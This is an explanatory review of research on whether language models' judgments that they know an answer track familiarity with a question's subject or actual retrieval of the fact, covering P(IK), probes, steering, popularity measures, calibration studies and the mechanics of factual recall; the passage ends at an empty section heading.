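# Familiarity and popularity in language models' judgments of whether they know an answer

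## What the familiarity explanation claims

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can answer factual questions using what it learned in training. When it lacks a fact, it often gives a plausible wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can predict which questions it will get right. This prediction, which the model can state in words or a researcher can read from the network's internals, is called a *know-or-don't-know judgment*. Models make these judgments better than chance, often much better. Sceptics offer the *familiarity explanation*, which holds that the model mostly registers how well it recognises the subject of the question, and that this works because it usually has facts about the subjects it recognises.

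Suppose a model can answer "German" when asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue but cannot name her doctoral supervisor. An enormous amount of text bears on the first question. The second also has a definite answer, but few documents give it. To judge the two questions differently, the model needs a signal that differs between them. Recognition of the name "Angela Merkel" cannot be that signal, because both questions contain it.

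The mother-tongue example comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), which splits a fact in the usual way into a *subject* (Merkel), a *relation* (mother tongue) and an *object* (German). The two Merkel questions have the same subject but different relations and objects.

### How researchers read and score a judgment

The simplest way to get a judgment is to ask for one. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, put the question "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two replies:

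J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then set J against Y, which is 1 if the model's actual answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Two measures describe how well J matches Y over many questions. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random question the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. It can also measure how well a signal separates any two groups, such as real and invented names. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the success rate. A calibrated model is right on about 70 per cent of the questions to which it assigns 70 per cent confidence. Doing well on one measure doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to every question it will get right and 0.8 to every question it will get wrong has a perfect AUROC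 but is badly overconfident on the questions it gets wrong.

Other methods use the model's internal state. A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from these activations. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) uses a linear probe, f(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The probe predicts that the model will get a fact right if the total is high and wrong if it is low. The weights w define a *direction* in the space of activations.

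A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observing what changes. In the single-author preprint *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered the model Gemma-4-12B along a direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar names. Steering one way raised *abstention* (declining to answer or saying "I don't know") from 24 per cent to 100 per cent on well-known names. Steering the opposite way lowered it from 73 per cent to zero on unknown names.

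### P(IK), the probability "I know"

The claim that models know what they know goes back largely to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They defined P(IK) as the probability, estimated by the model before any answer is proposed, that it will answer a given question correctly.

To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network, read its value at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model along with it. P(IK) therefore shows what a model can be trained to report about itself. It is weaker evidence about what determines whether a model without this training answers a question.

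On held-out questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia set, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 with good calibration. Training on trivia alone carried over unevenly to other tasks, and calibration on them was often poor. The AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, where any reader can see that big numbers make a problem look hard, but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing story passages.

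In one of their examples, the model gave a P(IK) of 18 per cent when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The figure rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. A model with access to the answer should give a higher P(IK), but a model that only registered familiar wording might do the same, because the article repeatedly uses the terms of the question.

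Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?", and they found only a small model-specific effect when they compared two models with different training data. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, later used the term *question-side information* for anything about a question, such as its topic or format, that another model could use equally well. If a model is good at science and weak at history, a classifier can score well by sorting questions into science and history, without detecting whether the model knows the answer to a particular question.

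The familiarity explanation is harder to dismiss than the worry about general difficulty, because familiarity depends on the model. Two models trained on different data will recognise different names. A judgment based on familiarity can therefore be specific to one model, and pass a comparison with a second model, without carrying any information about the fact asked for.

### Popularity, familiarity and retrievability

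*Popularity* is how prominent a subject is in the world's text. Researchers measure it independently of the model, using page views, the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject, or the number of documents that mention it. *Familiarity* is how strongly a particular model recognises the subject, regardless of what the model can recall about it. *Retrievability* is whether the model can produce the particular fact being asked for. The three usually rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse.

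Popularity is a poor guide to familiarity when a model has read little of the text in which a subject is popular. Brzezinka's graded study took 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten bands of Polish Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. Probes could separate real from invented names in all four model families. In the two families with heavy training on Polish text, the familiarity score also rose with page views, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which have no such emphasis, the correlation never passed 0.11. A before-and-after comparison gives stronger evidence than the contrast between families. With the same page views, the correlation was 0.102 for the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-NeMo and 0.277 for its descendant PLLuM-12B, which had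 further training on Polish text. The sample covers only about four independent families and subjects from one country, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but a page-view count is clearly an imperfect measure of what a given model recognises.

An earlier preprint by the same author shows that a name can be familiar to a model that fails to retrieve correct facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four sizes of the Polish model Bielik. Simple statistics of the activations separated famous from invented names at an AUROC of 0.95 or more in every size. When asked in one sentence who each of 42 famous athletes was, the four models, from smallest to largest, got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of them fully right. The marking was strict, since all five sampled answers had to pass and the judge made no allowance for answers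 cut off by a length limit. A milder rubric gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Under either rubric, the smallest model was wrong about most of the athletes, even though its activations clearly separated famous from invented names. It also rarely held back despite its weak recall, as Brzezinka counted only two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 sampled answers across all four sizes.

Producing an answer is an imperfect sign of having stored it. A model can be right by luck. Kadavath and colleagues repeat the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where a random pick is right about three times in four. A model can also fail to produce an answer it has stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving models the first token of an answer as a cue raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 83.0 to 92.2 per cent for the largest Gemma-3 model tested and from 23.9 to 52.5 per cent for the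 one-billion-parameter version. Some of that gain may come from better guessing, since the first token narrows the possible answers. The rest would come from facts that the models had stored but could not retrieve from the question alone.

### The cases that can test the explanation

A question can be familiar or unfamiliar to the model, and its answer can be retrievable or not, which gives four kinds of question. Fu and colleagues name the two errors. An *illusion* is a judgment that the model can answer when it cannot, and an *omission* is a judgment that it cannot answer when it can.

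| | The model can produce the fact | The model cannot produce the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar subject** | Merkel's mother tongue. A judgment from familiarity and a judgment from retrievability both come out as "I know". | Merkel's thesis supervisor. Familiarity gives "I know", an illusion. Retrievability gives "I don't know". |
| **Unfamiliar subject** | The district of a village that appears in a handful of documents, all of which name the district. Familiarity gives "I don't know", an omission. Retrievability gives "I know". | The club of an invented footballer. Both give "I don't know". |

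The two accounts predict the same judgment when the subject is familiar and the fact is retrievable, or when the subject is unfamiliar and the fact is missing. Only questions that pair a familiar subject with a missing fact, or an unfamiliar subject with a retrievable one, can distinguish between them.

A model can get a high AUROC by judging only whether a question's subject is familiar. Suppose that in 40 of 100 questions the subject is familiar and the model can retrieve the fact, in 40 neither is true, in 10 only the subject is familiar, and in 10 only the fact is retrievable. The model says "I know" whenever the subject is familiar and "I don't know" otherwise. It then marks as known 40 of the 50 questions it can answer and 10 of the 50 it can't. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80. On the 50 questions with familiar subjects alone, it scores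 0.5, the same as guessing. A score like the 0.864 for P(IK) on trivia is therefore compatible with either a lot of answer-specific knowledge or rather little.

Brzezinka's Bielik data contain a real example. Probes separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, a task for which familiarity is enough. They were erratic at separating correct descriptions of the famous athletes from false ones. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but another fell below the level that shuffled labels would produce, and with 42 athletes neither figure is reliable.

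Mixed cases are also common. Tamoyan and colleagues collected facts about 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs and tested whether Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had them. For 1,865 of the subjects, just over half, the model had at least one fact and lacked at least one other. Their test is loose, because it counts a fact as known if most of the answer's tokens rank among the model's top 500 candidates, even if the model would not say them. A stricter test would count many of these facts as not known, so the exact share is not reliable.

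### Three versions of the claim

"The judgment tracks familiarity" can mean more than one thing, and the versions make different predictions about Merkel.

On the *subject version*, the judgment depends on the name alone. Merkel is familiar, so the model judges that it knows her mother tongue, her supervisor and the name of her first schoolteacher alike. This version has a plausible basis in the network. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, and suggested that models might therefore have self-knowledge. Tamoyan and colleagues object that this treats knowledge as a matter of which entities a model knows, when a model can invent facts about an entity it knows.

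In the *association version*, the judgment depends on how strongly the model connects the subject with the relation. Many texts mention Merkel's doctorate in chemistry, but few of them name her supervisor. A model could therefore connect her strongly with doctoral work but not with her supervisor, and wrongly judge that it knows who the supervisor was. If asked for her record as a racing driver, it would rightly judge that it doesn't know, because it doesn't connect her with racing. Its judgments would vary sensibly between questions about Merkel, so an observer might well think they reflected knowledge of particular facts.

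On the *answer version*, the judgment depends on access to the object itself, and the familiarity explanation has given way to its rival.

An experiment that holds the subject fixed and varies the relation can refute the subject version but not the other two. Separating those requires questions in which subject and relation are equally well connected and only the object's availability differs, which is much harder to arrange. There is some reason to think the distinction exists inside the network. *Relation Before Entity* (2026), a study of simple prompts such as "The capital of France is", found that information about the relation begins to control the model's output in the middle layers, while the specific answer does so only in the late ones. At some depth, then, the relation "capital of" controls the output but the answer "Paris" does not yet. A judgment that drew on those middle layers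 could reflect the association without the answer.

Tamoyan and colleagues claim something close to the answer version. Their probe on Gemma 2 2B used the activations just before the model completes a statement of fact, and predicted whether the completion would be correct with an AUROC of 0.896. That average includes the 1,804 subjects for which the model recalled either every fact asked for or none, and the subject version would be enough to explain the probe's success on those. A probe could also learn which relations the model usually recalls correctly, since the dataset has only four per type of subject. The activations predict recall well, but the result does not yet show that the prediction depends on the answer rather than on the subject or the relation.

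### The human precedent

Psychologists had the same dispute decades earlier about people's *feeling of knowing*, the judgment, made before answering, that one can answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on problems such as 23 × 27 and had them decide quickly whether they could recall the answer or would have to compute it. How often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their decision better than whether they knew the answer did. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, recount that the time limit was 850 milliseconds, and that when the experimenters swapped multiplication for addition in a practised problem, people were just as likely to think they knew the new answer. Because people might have glimpsed the old answer and mistaken it for the new one, Schunn and colleagues showed some problems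 repeatedly while mostly preventing people from answering them. The decision to recall still followed exposure to the problem. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued instead that people start to search and infer that they know from how much comes to mind and how readily, whether or not it is correct. He rejected the idea of an internal monitor that checks whether an answer is stored without retrieving it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, later combined the two accounts, proposing that familiarity affects the judgment early and that what comes to mind affects it later, provided the question seemed familiar enough to pursue.

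None of this is evidence about language models. Fu and colleagues borrow the psychologists' term but say explicitly that their training method does not reproduce Koriat's process. But his account does show an ambiguity in the answer version. A model's judgment might depend on an attempt at retrieval and still be wrong, because the attempt quickly and strongly brought up the name of someone who never supervised Merkel.

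## How a subject's popularity affects accuracy and confidence

Language models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. A model that used a subject's familiarity to judge whether it knew an answer would therefore often be right, but that doesn't show that models judge this way. If they do, their confidence should also rise with the subject's popularity, including when their answers are wrong. The evidence on accuracy is strong, but the evidence on confidence is more complicated, partly because the answers models give also vary in popularity.

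### Measures of popularity

The easiest measure of a subject's popularity to obtain is the number of monthly views of its Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses it because counting names in a model's training text takes a great deal of computing, and some developers keep that text private. But page views don't measure how much has been written about a subject. They also change over time, so recent counts will overstate how much a model could have learned about a player who became famous after it was trained.

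In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared each entity's page views with the average log-probability that each of 22 models gave to the tokens of the entity's name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, and ranged from 0.51 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. This comparison is rough, because a name made of common words can be easy to predict even if the model has read nothing about the entity.

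Other researchers count the Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject. This count changes more slowly than page views, but it ignores article length, so a subject with short articles in forty languages outranks one with long articles in ten. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) used both an entity's number of connections in a database of facts and its frequency in the training text.

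All of these measures describe only the subject, so they give the same value whether the question is about Merkel's mother tongue or her doctoral supervisor. *Co-occurrence*, the number of documents in which two entities appear together, is more specific to the fact being asked about. For the question of where Dante was born, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Doing this for 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

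Co-occurrence counts are imperfect because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Counting also requires knowing the answer, so nobody can use it to decide in advance whether to trust a model. But counts from five English text collections ranked the trivia questions in much the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so researchers who can't see a model's training text have some justification for counting in Wikipedia instead.

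### Accuracy on popular and obscure subjects

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, to test how accuracy varies with popularity. They took 16 kinds of facts, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the database Wikidata and used fixed templates to turn them into questions. They tested ten models, the largest of which were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. For nearly every kind of fact, models were more often right about subjects with more page views. The correlation between page views and accuracy was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

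Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a six-billion-parameter model got 15 per cent right and the strongest GPT-3 model only 19 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the relation the question asked about. Models did well at naming the country a place is in, even when the place was obscure, probably because a place's name often suggests the country. A model can answer such a question correctly without having stored the fact.

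Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 per cent on trivia questions with about ten such documents to over 55 per cent on those with about ten thousand. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people given the relevant text did best on them. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had had many matching documents, so exposure to these documents causes at least part of the gain in accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of recognizing the subject from that of storing the fact, because a document that mentions both Dante and Florence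 contributes to both.

Another of their results separates the two better. When subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy correlated with neither the number of documents mentioning the subject nor the number mentioning the answer. Such questions can have a famous subject, like the one about Merkel's supervisor, and a judgment based on familiarity should then be wrong.

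Even so, popularity is useful in practice. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looked up a passage in Wikipedia only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each relation. Looking up a passage for every question did some harm, because on 10 per cent of questions an unhelpful passage turned a right answer from GPT-3 into a wrong one. The selective system reached 46.5 per cent accuracy, 5.3 points above the best system that treated every question alike. In effect, it predicted whether GPT-3 knew an answer without reading anything from the model. A model's own judgment of what it knows is therefore impressive only if it scores better than a rule of this kind.

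These experiments used models that are now several years old, so the exact accuracies are mostly of historical interest. In a 2026 survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia still treat rarely mentioned facts as an open problem and argue that common evaluation practices obscure failures on them. Part of the reason is that a model can get a high average on a test with many questions about famous subjects even if it answers few questions about obscure ones correctly.

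### Popularity and confidence

Du and colleagues' work concerns how firmly a model holds its answers. They put a sentence such as "Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved. Averaged over many such sentences, this gives the *susceptibility* of the question:

χ = Σ p(c) × KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) )

Here q is the question, c is the added sentence, A is the answer, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A susceptibility of zero means the added sentences had no effect. In one model from the open Pythia family, Du and colleagues found lower susceptibility for entities that appeared more often in the training text. Familiarity could explain this, but so could stored facts, since a model is more likely to have stored the capital of a country that appears often in that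 text.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, made a more direct attempt to separate the influences on confidence. They asked models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 2023 version of ChatGPT. For confidence, they averaged the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens g₁ to g_T of its own answer:

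c = (1/T) × Σ P(gᵢ | g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁)

This kind of confidence was far too high. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on films to 35 per cent on birthplaces, but its average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.79. Qwen2.5 7B also averaged 0.79 confidence on birthplaces but got only 4 per cent of them right.

The researchers then compared confidence with three counts: the language editions covering the subject, those covering the model's answer, and the Wikipedia documents mentioning both. The counts tend to rise together, so the researchers used *partial correlations*. To isolate the effect of the subject's popularity, for example, they ranked all the questions on each measure, removed the part of the popularity and confidence ranks that the other two counts could predict, and correlated the remainders. The table gives the lowest and highest results across models. It includes only three models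 for basketball because the Qwen2.5 models got too few birthplaces right to analyse.

| Partial correlation with confidence | Subject's popularity | Co-occurrence of subject and given answer | Given answer's popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all answers | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.60 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Films, wrong answers | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Songs, all answers | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
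| Songs, wrong answers | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Basketball, all answers | 0.15 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.19 | −0.18 to 0.13 |
| Basketball, wrong answers | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The first column fits poorly with the subject version of the familiarity explanation, which holds that the name alone determines the judgment. For films and songs, the subject's popularity was only weakly related to confidence once the other counts were fixed, and almost unrelated to it among wrong answers to film questions. Confidence was much more strongly related to the subject's co-occurrence with the model's answer. A model was more confident in naming a director, right or wrong, if Wikipedia often mentions that person alongside the film. This resembles Koriat's account of the human feeling of knowing, in which the feeling depends on how easily an answer comes to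 mind.

On films, the subject's popularity also predicted whether the five open models were right (0.20 to 0.32) better than it predicted how confident they were (0.10 to 0.14). If confidence came mainly from recognising the film, popularity should predict confidence better than accuracy. The comparison is rough because the accuracy analysis controlled for the counts for the correct answer, while the confidence analysis controlled for the counts for the answer the model gave.

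For the basketball questions, by contrast, the subject's popularity was the only count consistently and positively related to confidence on wrong answers, though only modestly. A player and a birthplace typically appear together in only one to four Wikipedia documents, so co-occurrence could not vary much. Recognizing the subject may matter more when a model has hardly any association between the subject and an answer. But the evidence for this is thin, covering only three models and one relation, and the basketball questions differ from the others in more than how often the subject and answer appear together.

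A more basic reason not to treat these results as a refutation is that the probability of an answer's tokens is not a judgment made before answering. Training teaches a model to predict which words follow which, so we would expect an answer often found near the subject to get a high probability. A model asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" might still rely on how familiar the subject's name is.

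Ni and colleagues asked the models to judge whether they knew the answer, but ran no partial correlations on the replies. The replies matched the models' actual success 62.9 per cent of the time on average. A rule that used only the subject's number of language editions, with the best threshold for each model and dataset, matched it 64.5 per cent of the time. The models' judgments were thus no more accurate than a simple measure of how well known the subject was. The familiarity explanation would predict this, but two methods can have similar scores and fail on different questions.

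### What models say when they are wrong

Ni and colleagues report that about 40 to 70 per cent of wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, and conclude that models tend to give familiar names when recall fails. But if wrong and correct answers were drawn at random from the same pool, the wrong one would be more popular about half the time. For the five open models, the share was 44 to 64 per cent on films and songs, which is not far from half. On birthplaces it was 69 to 79 per cent, so the models clearly favoured popular answers there.

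The popularity of the wrong answers also varied by topic. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, the median person it named had pages in 5 language editions, against 21 for the true director. Its wrong birthplaces were more widely covered than the true ones, with a median of 186 editions against 75. ChatGPT often repeated the same places, and only 13 per cent of its wrong birthplaces were distinct. A large city is a sensible guess when a model doesn't know where a player was born, since many players come from large cities. The basketball result may reflect reasonable guessing as much as a bias towards familiar names. But ChatGPT was too confident for this kind of guess, with an average probability of nearly 0.8.

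When models answered wrongly, they seldom chose an answer that appeared alongside the subject in Wikipedia more often than the correct answer did. This happened in only 5 to 16 per cent of the open models' errors on films and songs, but in 33 to 47 per cent of their errors on basketball. In most of the film and song errors, the models missed the correct answer even though it appeared alongside the subject at least as often as the wrong one.

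### Correcting confidence with popularity

If popularity makes models overconfident, information about popularity should help correct the overconfidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three counts. Average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the *expected calibration error* fell from 0.356 to 0.050. This error is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

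Most of this improvement did not depend on popularity. The models' confidence was generally too high, and any method that learns from examples can lower it. A network of the same design, given only the confidence score, reduced the calibration error to 0.052. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts scores without changing their order, lowered confidence on wrong answers to 0.305 by itself, a drop about nine-tenths as large as the total fall.

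The counts helped in a different way, by separating right answers from wrong ones. The network given only confidence had an AUROC of 0.840, practically the same as the unadjusted scores (0.839). Adding co-occurrence raised it to 0.877. Co-occurrence also improved AUROC when the researchers trained the network on one model and tested it on another (0.830 to 0.861), and improved it less when they trained and tested it on different datasets (0.828 to 0.845).

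This result is more simply explained by the co-occurrence count acting as a fact check than by models neglecting something they know about the link between a subject and an answer. When Llama 3 8B named the right director, a median of 11 Wikipedia documents mentioned both the film and the person, compared with a median of zero when it named a wrong one. A method that lowers confidence when no document mentions both is therefore using information from Wikipedia rather than from the model. When Ni and colleagues had the models estimate the three counts themselves, the estimates supplied only a little of the missing information. They raised the share of answers that the network classified correctly from 77.1 to 79.0 per cent, whereas the real counts raised it to 83.7 per cent.

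### Popular wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Researchers can't control the popularity of the wrong answers a model gives to open questions, so Abdallah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. They took 12,210 questions from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each. They then built several versions of each question from these wrong answers, using page views to measure popularity. In one version, the three wrong options were random. In another, which they call the popular trap, all three were more popular than the correct answer. In a third, all three were less popular, where enough such candidates existed. They tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose.

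Models' accuracy fell from 0.45 when the chosen option had low popularity to 0.03 when it was among the most popular, but their average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59. Abdallah and colleagues interpret this as models trusting famous names that are wrong.

The fall in accuracy follows largely from the design. According to an appendix, the figures come from the popular trap, where the correct answer is always the least popular of the four options. Popularity scores run from 0 to 1, with the most popular option in each question at 1, and the "high" group contains choices that score above 0.7. If the correct answer scored above 0.7 in 40 of 1,000 such questions, close to the share reported for MuSiQue, the dataset behind these figures, every option in those 40 questions would also score above 0.7. A model choosing at random would therefore make 40 high-popularity choices there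 and get 10 right. In the other 960 questions, at least one wrong option scores above 0.7 and the correct one doesn't, so the model would make at least 240 high-popularity choices, all of them wrong. In total, at most 10 in 280 of its high-popularity choices would be right, or 3.6 per cent. Random choice, with no preference for popular options, is thus enough to produce an accuracy of about 0.03.

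The same problem affects another of the study's figures. When models had already answered a question correctly without seeing any options, 99.8 per cent of their later errors in the popular trap version were options more popular than the correct answer. Every wrong option in that version is more popular than the correct answer, so almost any error would fit this description.

Overall accuracy is a fairer test, and it differed little between conditions. Averaged over models and datasets, it was 42.5 per cent with random wrong options, 43.8 per cent in the popular trap and 43.3 per cent with less popular options. On the largest dataset, EntityQuestions, the models averaged 51 per cent in the popular trap and about 45 per cent with less popular options. The researchers suggest that globally famous names are sometimes easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question. They also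 note that 29 per cent of the errors in the trap were on questions the same model got right with less popular options. But since accuracy was no lower in the trap, the models must have got at least as many questions right in the trap and wrong with less popular options.

Confidence stayed level, which is more informative because nothing in the design forces it. Choices in the high-popularity group were almost always wrong, yet on average the models were about as sure of them as of low-popularity choices, nearly half of which were right. A model with a good sense of its own knowledge should have been much less sure of the high-popularity choices. Judging by familiarity doesn't quite explain the result either, because confidence should then have risen with the fame of the chosen option.

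The averages also combine models that behave very differently, and individual models' confidence sometimes varied with popularity. On EntityQuestions, 21 of the 22 models were less confident when they picked a more popular option in the trap, with correlations as strong as −0.39. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the correlations were weaker, at −0.27 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and close to zero for several small models. Since the popular options in the trap were wrong, lower confidence in them was appropriate. Many of the models' confidence levels therefore partly reflected their errors, but not enough to bring confidence close to accuracy.

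In a further version of the test, the correct choice was "none of the above" and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose "none of the above" 11 per cent of the time, the famous name 34 per cent, and the obscure names about 27 per cent each. They somewhat favoured the famous name, but the larger failure was that they rarely rejected all three names. Rates varied greatly between models; on MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 7B chose "none of the above" 3.2 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6 per cent. A difference that large probably reflects how each model handles the phrase more than what it knows.

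Abdallah and colleagues also ran the MuSiQue questions on some stronger commercial models, and popular wrong options lowered their accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.1 per cent right with random wrong options, 58.7 per cent with popular ones and 67.3 per cent with less popular ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.8, 55.4 and 64.6 per cent in the same three conditions. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 5.6 points with popular wrong options. The subjects of the questions were the same throughout, so these losses come from the popularity of the wrong options and not from the obscurity of the subjects. They suggest that more capable models can still mistake a familiar answer for a correct one, even though this effect was barely visible in the smaller models' overall scores.

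## How a network registers that it recognises a name

Page views and document counts are measured outside the model. For a model to judge by familiarity, something inside the network must already differ between names it recognises and names it doesn't before it starts to answer. Research on how models recall facts suggests where this difference could come from.

### The steps of factual recall

Most language models are *transformers*, and each of their layers has two parts. The *attention* part brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The *MLP* part (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's existing activations, so for token i at layer ℓ

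x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x stands for the activations, a for the output of attention and m for the output of the MLP. Researchers can remove one of these outputs and see what the model loses. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this with two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). They used about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

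The network first gathers information about a subject at the last token of the name. A name often spans several tokens, as when "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the last can draw on the whole name because attention gives a token access only to itself and earlier tokens. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items and counted how many of these occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The name's tokens alone, averaged before any layer had processed them, gave only 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. Most of the added information came from the early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2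 cut the share by about 88 per cent, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Information about the subject arrives there in later layers. Geva and colleagues found this order by preventing the last token from attending to other tokens for a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, with the greatest effect in later layers.

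In the final step, attention extracts the requested attribute from the information collected at the name. For 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the output of attention in at least one layer favoured the eventual answer over every other token. At the name itself, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average. A model can therefore collect plenty of information about a subject, such as Beats Music, before it ranks the answer, "Apple", highly.

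Every prompt in the study had a correct completion, so the results describe successful recall and do not show which step goes wrong when a model fails. How the two parts of a layer divide the work may also vary by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models.

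### Where a recognition signal can arise

A recognition signal could come from the information the network collects at the end of a name. If the early layers add a lot of information to "Merkel" and little to an invented name, the activations will differ, and later layers could respond to that difference without using any particular fact.

Some networks may also have a more direct signal. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", individual MLP neurons, mostly in the first few layers, that respond selectively to one entity, including its aliases, misspellings of its name and its name in other languages. Suppressing an entity's cells in Qwen2.5-7B made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating a single cell often made it recall facts consistent with the entity. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models. Such a neuron could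 give a model access to what it has stored about Merkel, but its activity would be little indication of whether that includes her supervisor's name.

The information a signal can carry also depends on its position in the prompt. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes before the relation, so the activations at "Merkel" are the same whatever relation follows. A judgment based only on these activations would fit the subject version of the familiarity explanation.

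In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes before the name, so the activations at the name can reflect the relation too. By the end of a prompt, the model has processed both the subject and the relation, whatever their order. A signal there could reflect the association between the two, access to the answer, or just the name, since attention may have carried the signal over from it.

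### Estimating how much a model knows about a subject

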